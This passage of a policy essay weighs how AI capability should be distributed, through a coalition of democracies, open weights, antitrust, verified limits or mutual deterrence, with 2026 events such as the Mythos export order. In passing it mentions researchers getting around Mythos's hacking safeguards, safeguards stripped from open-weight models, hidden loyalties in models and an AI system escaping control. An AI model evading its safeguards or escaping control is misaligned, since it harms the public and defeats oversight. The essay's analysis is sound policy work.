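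None of the three proposals is likely to become law soon. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January lapses with the present Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) says this makes strong AI legislation much more likely. But a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in January, most of it would take effect in mid-2028, and by Amodei's forecast, powerful AI could exist before then.

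Amodei's four safeguards are unusual because they all restrict the state. One would ban fully autonomous weapons at home, ideally including their use by police. Another would make such weapons accountable to courts and legislatures, perhaps by giving a judge or legal panel an off switch, or by having developers train the systems to recognize legitimate authority. The main American rule on these weapons is currently a Pentagon directive calling for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a secretary of war can rewrite without asking Congress.

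His third safeguard would stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk for domestic surveillance, the practice behind one of Anthropic's two limits. The House passed a similar restriction in April 2024, voting 219 to 199 to make agencies get a warrant for data they now buy, but the Senate never voted on the bill. If the bill had become law, "all lawful uses" would have excluded some of the surveillance Amodei objected to, and Anthropic and the Pentagon would have had less to argue about.

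The last safeguard would give anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as good as the AI the government uses in that case. This would narrow the gap between the executive's AI and everyone else's, but it wouldn't help people who don't know the government is acting against them, such as targets of secret surveillance.

### The state of American democracy, and what voters want

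The argument for a democratic lead was easier to make when the United States was a less contested example of democracy. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries using thousands of expert judgments. Its *Democracy Report 2026* stopped classifying the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than 50 years. The country's liberal democracy score fell by 24% in a single year. V-Dem's experts thought Congress was doing much less to constrain the president, while their ratings of elections barely changed.

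Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties, recorded a milder decline. Its 2026 report gave the United States 81 out of 100, down three points from the year before, and still rated it "Free".

Both ratings depend on experts' opinions, which can follow the mood of the time. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), looked at more objective indicators around the world, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a general decline. The midterms are evidence of that kind for the United States. The president's party lost both houses of Congress, which suggests that elections there can still take power away from people who hold it. V-Dem's finding about Congress is more worrying for AI, because every safeguard in the table except the Accord needs Congress to act, and several would need it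 to stand up to a president afterward.

Voters don't seem to want a race. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% wanted fewer rules and development as fast as possible. AP-NORC titled a poll it published in October 2026 *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A Reuters/Ipsos survey that Castro cites found that 57% of Americans opposed a data center in their own community, although people often oppose large buildings nearby without opposing what goes on inside.

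Respondents to these polls chose between speed and safety. They didn't have to choose between a faster program and a Chinese lead, and many might want both strict rules and first place. Supporters of a lead can therefore argue that the polls leave out the hard part of the choice, but they can't claim that the public has asked them to hurry.

### The atomic monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949, a democracy, the United States, was the only country with nuclear weapons. It didn't use its monopoly to conquer or disarm anyone. It let the Soviet Union take control of Eastern Europe, and when Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, it flew in food and coal. People who want democracies to lead in AI often find this reassuring, because Stalin would presumably have behaved differently with the same monopoly.

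But the American arsenal was also weaker than people assumed. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982), found that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. A war with these weapons would have killed a great many people without stopping the Soviet army from marching into Western Europe. So the American nuclear monopoly is weak evidence about how a democracy would behave with a decisive advantage.

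The American lead in nuclear weapons was less reassuring to allies. British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to keep sharing the work after the war. In 1946, Congress ended the sharing by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which made nearly all nuclear information secret. Most members of Congress had never been told about the agreement. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

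Control at home partly succeeded. The same act gave the weapons program to a civilian commission, over the objections of officers who wanted it. In July 1948, Truman refused to hand the bombs to the military, saying he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. This was the kind of civilian control people now want for military AI, but it rested with one person. Truman had claimed the decision for himself the day after Nagasaki, and a policy paper of September 1948 confirmed that it belonged to the president. Congress didn't vote on this, and the president can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

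Secrecy weakened the other checks. The size of the stockpile was so closely held that even Truman got no formal briefing on it until April 1947. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the program injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, most or all of whom hadn't agreed to it. An official of the civilian commission then ordered staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The government used national security to hide this crime against its own citizens for decades, beginning when no other country had the bomb. In 1993, Eileen Welsome, a reporter in Albuquerque, identified about five of the patients, and most of the other names became known later.

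The comparison with the atomic bomb is imperfect. No one has a monopoly on AI, and the American lead is a matter of months. The government owned every atomic bomb, whereas companies own today's AI models and sell them to almost anyone, which makes secrecy harder. But unlike a bomb, AI is something officials can use every day, to read messages or decide whom to investigate. A government with an AI lead would therefore have many more chances to misuse it, and far more ways to do so quietly.

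### One national project or several

Some people who take the nuclear comparison seriously want the United States to merge its frontier laboratories into one government project. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build human-level general AI. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be running a project like this by 2027 or 2028.

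Security is the best argument for merging the American laboratories into one project. China could steal the same secrets from whichever laboratory guarded them worst. If three laboratories each had an 80% chance of protecting their secrets for a year, and the chances were independent, all three would succeed only about half the time. One project would have fewer staff to bribe and fewer buildings to guard, and the government could protect it with methods that companies can't use. A merger would also end the race among American companies, which gives each of them a reason to cut safety work.

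However, a single project would be a more valuable target, and every hostile intelligence service would concentrate on it. If that lowered its chance of keeping its secrets to a half, the advantage would be gone. The Manhattan Project was a single organization with armed guards and a fenced town, and Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow. On Parrack's figures, running one project instead of three would also not free up much of the country's computing power.

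In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that several projects would be better than one merged project, mainly because a single project would concentrate so much power. They thought the effects of merging on security and on the race with China could be good or bad. With several projects, laboratories can test one another's models for hidden loyalties, an employee who objects can work somewhere else, and no single official can redirect all of the country's most capable AI. Critics reply that power could become far more concentrated if China stole the technology or an AI system escaped control, and that ordinary people could wait a few years for the best models without much harm. That reply would be strong if a merged project reliably gave its power back afterward.

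Putting the government in charge wouldn't necessarily remove the companies' influence. In the Apex AI story from 80,000 Hours, the US government merges all American AI development because it fears China is catching up. Apex gets three of the nine seats on the council in charge, and within a few years its executives are steering it. The real government would face the same difficulty, because almost everyone who knows how to build a frontier model works or has worked for an AI lab.

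The government could get some of both by keeping several companies and making all of them meet security standards that it sets and tests. Parts of the three proposals in Congress could support this. The standards would be expensive and would slow the companies down, though security for the Manhattan Project was also expensive.

The Pentagon dispute would have been impossible under a single project. Hegseth would have had no supplier to threaten, and the generals would never have had to wonder whether the next version of Claude would follow orders. There would have been no company to publish the government's demands, refuse them and sue. An engineer who objected to mass surveillance could have resigned, but the secrecy rules would probably have kept the public from learning why.

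## Sharing the lead among democracies, and the alternatives to a lead

Critics of the present distribution of AI capability have to propose an alternative, and people who want democracies to lead have to say which democracies would share the lead. Their proposals are easier to compare if we apply each to the same event, in which a company finishes a model that finds software flaws far better than any earlier model.

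Anthropic's Mythos models are the closest real case of sharing a lead. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity benchmarks. Roughly 50 organizations had access to it from early April 2026, and by early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries and predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

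At least one company got there sooner. In November, Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. British government testers found that it did about as well as the June version of Mythos 5 at breaking into three simulated corporate networks (AI Security Institute, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Within about five months, a tightly restricted ability had become available for anyone to download. The table uses that interval as a baseline.

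| Arrangement | Who would have the model first | When China and criminals would have one as good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coalition of democracies | The American developer, then approved organizations in member countries | After about five months, or later if chip controls slow Chinese laboratories |
| Open weights | Everyone, or chosen defenders shortly before everyone else | Immediately, or after that short delay |
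| Antitrust and access rules | The developer, then all qualified customers on equal terms | After about five months |
| Verified limits | Nobody until inspectors approved it, or a joint institution | China at the same time as other members; criminals only after a leak |
| Mutual deterrence | Whichever country built it | After about five months, unless China sabotaged the project |

### A coalition of democracies

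Members of Amodei's coalition of democracies would share chips and deny them to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety tests, coordinate the approval of AI-designed drugs, and defend one another with drones, cyberdefenses and shared intelligence. Governments that used AI for repression couldn't belong. Amodei would start with countries that are already democratic and admit others as they met the standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

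The United States, the leading member, would have trouble meeting those standards itself. Amodei wants every member to have safeguards like the four he proposes for the United States, but Congress hasn't enacted those four.

The plan would share chips among friendly countries, but not control of the models. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the American government would still have authority over American companies. Amodei doesn't propose joint ownership of frontier models or a vote on who may use them. A Canadian power company would get the flaw-finding model if the developer selected that company and the American government didn't object.

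The American government did object on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or to Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards for general use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

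The reported reason was serious, since researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. But the department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, and applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown, a law firm, called that unprecedented.

Canada had received access to Mythos only that month, according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*. The order reportedly also cut off Britain, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, and the British institute that tests frontier models (Digital Watch, *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*). British officials asked for their access back, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* cited reports that the Trump administration would refuse. On June 26, Washington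 let selected American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos again. It withdrew the order on June 30, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

The cutoff lasted 18 days, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it chooses (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). In September, an EU spokesman confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The agency had waited about three months for the model, and two months later anyone could download an equally capable one for free.

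Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, warned in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that building data centers in France wouldn't be enough, because Washington could still order an American company to switch off the service running inside them.

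Allies have more power over chips. A coalition would need the Netherlands (ASML), Taiwan (TSMC) and South Korea, which makes most high-bandwidth memory, to keep chips from China, so these countries could demand guaranteed access to American models in return for their help. Europe hasn't secured such a deal. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while Washington was still restricting their access to the best models.

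Export coalitions also depend on companies in every member country complying, because a few sales can undo years of restraint. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated bans on sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which delayed Soviet access to Western technology. But in the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced machines for making quieter submarine propellers.

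A coalition would also give China another reason to catch up. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China couldn't leave in American hands alone (Shen, *Mutually assured disruption?*, 2026). Zhou's company could profit from a Chinese program, but the government is worried too. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and an OpenAI model as risks to Chinese infrastructure (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). Chip controls could slow a Chinese response, but they are unlikely to make Beijing less determined.

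### The countries left outside

Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, agrees with Amodei that governments should be able to block dangerous models. But in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), he argues that a closed group of countries can't govern risks that cross its borders. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition.

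Ryan doubts that a coalition could verify what happens in the countries it excludes, where some of the risk would be. He also doubts that those countries would accept rules they did not help write. He prefers the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which include rivals as well as friends.

The nuclear example supports Amodei more than Ryan acknowledges. The 1968 treaty allowed five countries to keep nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed a group to restrict their nuclear sales. Nuclear governance has therefore combined inspections across most of the world with a small group that withholds technology. Amodei's coalition would also withhold technology, but it would have no way to inspect Chinese laboratories, so Ryan's strongest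 point is about verification.

Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big advance in AI. Countries most exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons would help set the testing standards, and arms-control specialists would help design inspections that rivals could accept. He would also give a body with a wider membership than any one coalition the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. That last step would be the hardest, because the United States and China would have to let outsiders block their companies' models.

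Ryan acknowledges that inspections can fail for political reasons. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying the ban on biological weapons, ending years of negotiations. He takes this as a reason to start early on AI, but it is also a reason to doubt that Washington would accept foreign inspectors in its laboratories.

He complains that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits. In the flaw-finding example, those countries would get some protection without joining anything, because many of Anthropic's new partners maintain software that organizations elsewhere depend on. A repair made in California can also protect a hospital in Kenya that uses the same software.

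The hospital still has to install the repair. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft had published a fix. Countries with fewer technicians and older computers could take longer to install fixes. The attackers used a flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and reportedly kept to itself for more than five years. Anyone relying on another country's model has to trust that country's government to report flaws rather than save them for spying.

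### Open models and public computing

If the flaw-finding model were published, no one would need Washington's permission to use it. Publishing it would also reduce the power of a few American companies over everyone else more than Amodei's coalition would. But criminals and hostile governments would get the model on the same day as everyone else.

When British testers gave Kimi K3.1 Pro hacking tasks, it refused none of them, and the testers didn't need to get around any safeguards. A successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. The networks were simulated, so the tests didn't measure how often the model would succeed against a company whose security staff were fighting back.

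Anthropic has also accused the Chinese company Zhipu of publishing a model with powerful hacking abilities, GLM-5.3, with weak safeguards (Ahmed, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the British findings about Kimi make the general worry credible. Anyone can remove even strong safeguards from an open-weight model.

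Some people consider the speed at which open models catch up a decisive argument against restrictions. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from American, British and other allied cyber agencies as an admission that nobody can keep AI hacking abilities from attackers. In July, the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

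A five-month delay still has some value. Anthropic's partners now find flaws faster than people can check and repair them, so each extra month lets them fix more before attackers have an equally good model. But the delay helps only people who get the repairs, and restricted access leaves most defenders waiting to use the model. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers will need the most advanced cyber tools. As of June, about 200 organizations had been chosen for Mythos Preview.

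Restrictions also make it harder for outsiders to check a model. The June order reportedly cut the British institute off from Mythos, but nobody could cut it off from Kimi after Moonshot published the parameters. Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. This is a good argument for giving independent researchers access, but that doesn't require giving everyone the parameters on the first day.

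Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried a compromise in August by giving GLM-5.3 to trusted partners first and offering a service that scans software for vulnerabilities (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). A developer could do the same with the flaw-finding model, giving defenders a few months before publishing it. But the developer would still choose the partners and the date, and would have to guess how long repairs would take.

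If an American company published the model, the United States would lose any lead in that model but keep its lead in compute. Parrack estimates that it could still run about nine times as many copies as China. But Chinese companies currently publish many of the strongest open models, and the Chinese government could stop them from doing so. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts think China may tighten its rules on such models. A country that used these models to avoid depending on the United States would then depend on the Chinese government to keep allowing their release.

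Governments could fund their own alternatives. *The $900 Billion Question* (Dhar, 2025) recommends public compute, shared datasets and a global research commons that an organization such as UNESCO could coordinate. Its best example is India, where the government has given developers access to a national compute grid and a library of datasets and models in many languages. This approach gives developing countries a part in building AI, whereas Amodei's plan mostly offers them benefits.

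Public money is much scarcer than private money. Dhar's foundation supports Current AI, a €400 million public-interest project based in France, but four American companies raised $40 billion in 2024. In 2025, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model whose largest version has 70 billion parameters, one-fortieth as many as Kimi K3. A commons funded on this scale probably couldn't build the flaw-finding model, but it could run other people's open models for hospitals and small software projects that can't afford the chips.

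### Antitrust and other limits on company power

Courts and legislatures could leave the models closed and limit what their owners do with them. *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, recommends antitrust law, protections for human rights and public alternatives to corporate AI. It argues that the largest AI companies profit from conflicts no matter who wins. For example, when campaigners use AI to flood an agency with comments, the agency buys AI to read them.

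Antitrust authorities could break up a company, ban exclusive deals, or make it serve customers on equal terms. Requiring equal terms would matter most in the example. The developer could still screen out criminals, but it couldn't give the flaw-finding model to one cloud company and refuse that company's competitors.

Antitrust cases take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won in August 2024, and got a decision on remedies in September 2025. The judge restricted Google's exclusive contracts but refused to break up the company. If a court took five years to order equal access to a model, open-weight laboratories would have matched that model after five months. A standing law on access could work faster because nobody would have to prove a monopoly first.

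AT&T's 1956 antitrust settlement is a more encouraging precedent. The company agreed to license its existing patents, including those of Bell Labs, without charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger and colleagues found a lasting increase in innovation outside telephone equipment, but none inside it, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. A rule that made AI laboratories license their methods might fail for a similar reason, because competitors would still need the chips.

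Breaking up a laboratory would also reduce the American lead. If a court split a leading laboratory's chips equally between two companies that didn't share results, each would have 1.75 times a Chinese rival's compute, instead of Parrack's figure of 3.5, and do research about 1.3 times as fast as the rival, instead of 1.9. Each could still stay ahead on these figures, but with less room to slow down for safety.

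It isn't clear that antitrust law would require a breakup, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another and US law allows companies to be large if they don't abuse their position. Antitrust law can also discourage competitors from agreeing to slow down together, even when the public would benefit. And it does nothing about concentrated government power, since the Commerce Department could have sent its June order to six companies as easily as to one.

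The AI Now Institute wants broader limits, including what it calls a "zero-trust" agenda. In a 2023 version, the institute and two other groups proposed that companies should have to prove their systems safe at every stage, instead of leaving victims to prove harm. Anthropic would therefore need evidence that its safeguards worked before releasing Mythos, its flaw-finding model. It has admitted that it doesn't yet have safeguards strong enough to give Mythos to the public, so it would have failed this test for general release.

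The institute also wants communities to resist data centers. Local campaigns in the Netherlands and Chile helped pause construction, which suggests that voters can sometimes limit an industry without waiting for national legislation. A widespread pause in the United States would slow the companies and reduce their power, but it would also shrink the country's compute lead. Someone who considers a Chinese lead the greater danger would want China to accept a limit too.

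### Verified limits and joint projects

China and the United States could agree not to build certain models. In the flaw-finding example, a developer would declare a large training run, inspectors would test the result, and the model would stay locked up until companies had repaired the worst flaws. A limit that worked would reduce the danger from both countries. It would also leave most of the chips with the companies that own them now.

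Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verifying a ban on superintelligence. They argue that a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and that inspections have worked under those conditions before. That description fits a secret military project better than a commercial laboratory. A model that finds software flaws may also write ordinary software, and its developer could train both abilities in the same building.

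Inspectors would need a record of what the chips had computed. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that advanced chips occasionally save part of the model being trained. The developer would record how the model was trained, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check that the record matched the saved pieces. Governments would also have to track chip sales so that nobody could train a model on undeclared hardware.

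The largest projects would be hard to hide, since Cottier and Bye could estimate the size of Huawei's Horinger site from satellite images. But if the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a project that needs Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents today would need only about 9,000 in two years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit and checking smaller data centers.

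There is a serious risk that countries would cheat on an agreement to limit AI. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret program, helped by the treaty's lack of inspections. The IAEA did inspect Iraq in the 1980s, but Iraq hid much of its nuclear program because inspectors mostly visited sites it had declared. A limit on AI would need inspectors who could also visit undeclared sites.

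*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes further by proposing a joint project in which one international institution would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban similar work elsewhere and share the benefits. China and the United States would then have the flaw-finding model at the same time, and poorer members could get help with repairs.

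Putting every frontier model in one organization would be the most concentrated arrangement. Its members would have to agree on who could vote and prevent a few officials or scientists from taking control. If they failed, there would be no competing laboratory to fall back on. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority, but wanted inspections and controls before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the talks failed.

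China has made its own proposals for governing AI internationally. In his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, Xi Jinping called for testing, human control and an equal right to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which China hopes to host in Shanghai.

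These proposals offer developing countries a larger role than Amodei does, but they don't set a limit on frontier models that inspectors would check. They would also help China by making American export controls look illegitimate. Chen's article on AI risks begins with threats to "political security", including the spread of political rumors. A global safety body that accepted this definition of risk could help governments censor their critics.

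Some people who want democracies to lead would have a coalition first gain enough of an advantage to bargain from strength, and then seek a treaty. Amadori and colleagues note that people who hold this view rarely predict with confidence that the coalition will win. If it doesn't win, the years spent widening the gap may have made an agreement harder to reach. Even if it does, China may reasonably ask what would stop the coalition from changing the terms. Inspections on both sides would help, and so would some limit on the coalition's ability to cut China off whenever it wanted.

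### Mutual deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. They argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no superpower would accept a large disadvantage in AI, because its rival might use a superintelligence to overpower it or might lose control of the system. A state that expected this would disable its rival's project first. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Wang had bought a newspaper advertisement urging Trump to win the AI war six weeks earlier.

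A state could start by spying on a rival's AI project and secretly damaging its training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center's computers or bomb the building. The threat might persuade both countries to stop short of superintelligence, so neither would have to carry it out. Each would keep its ordinary AI industry, and an authoritarian rival would have no more right to a decisive advantage than a democracy would.

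The flaw-finding model probably wouldn't be threatening enough to provoke an attack. Chinese officials have described Mythos as a danger, but they haven't publicly threatened to destroy it. Such a model could still upset the balance, because its owner could find ways into the other side's data centers while fixing the flaws in its own. American officials said Mythos found flaws in classified US systems within hours (Euronews, *Anthropic AI cracked classified US systems within hours, officials say*, 2026). If it could find flaws in Chinese systems as quickly, the United States might be able to sabotage Chinese projects for several months before China could retaliate as effectively.

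Better security protects a lead from theft, as Parrack wants, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it also makes deterrence more dangerous. If laboratories keep out hackers and spies, as they have good reason to do, a rival can no longer stop them with quiet sabotage. It would have to threaten missile strikes instead, which could start a war.

Knowing when to act is also hard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a country has to act beforehand, on an estimate of what a rival's software will soon be able to do. Even a small error rate becomes serious over time. If each country had, to invent a number, a 5% chance every year of wrongly deciding that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in 10 years would be 64%.

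Inspectors could reduce these mistakes by showing each side what the other was building. Deterrence would then depend on much of the same verification as a treaty, though a credible threat of sabotage might give both countries a reason to accept the inspections.

MAIM wouldn't give American or Chinese citizens any control over their own government or laboratories. Countries without frontier projects would have even less influence. They couldn't threaten to disable an American or Chinese project on equal terms, but those that hosted one of its data centers could become targets.
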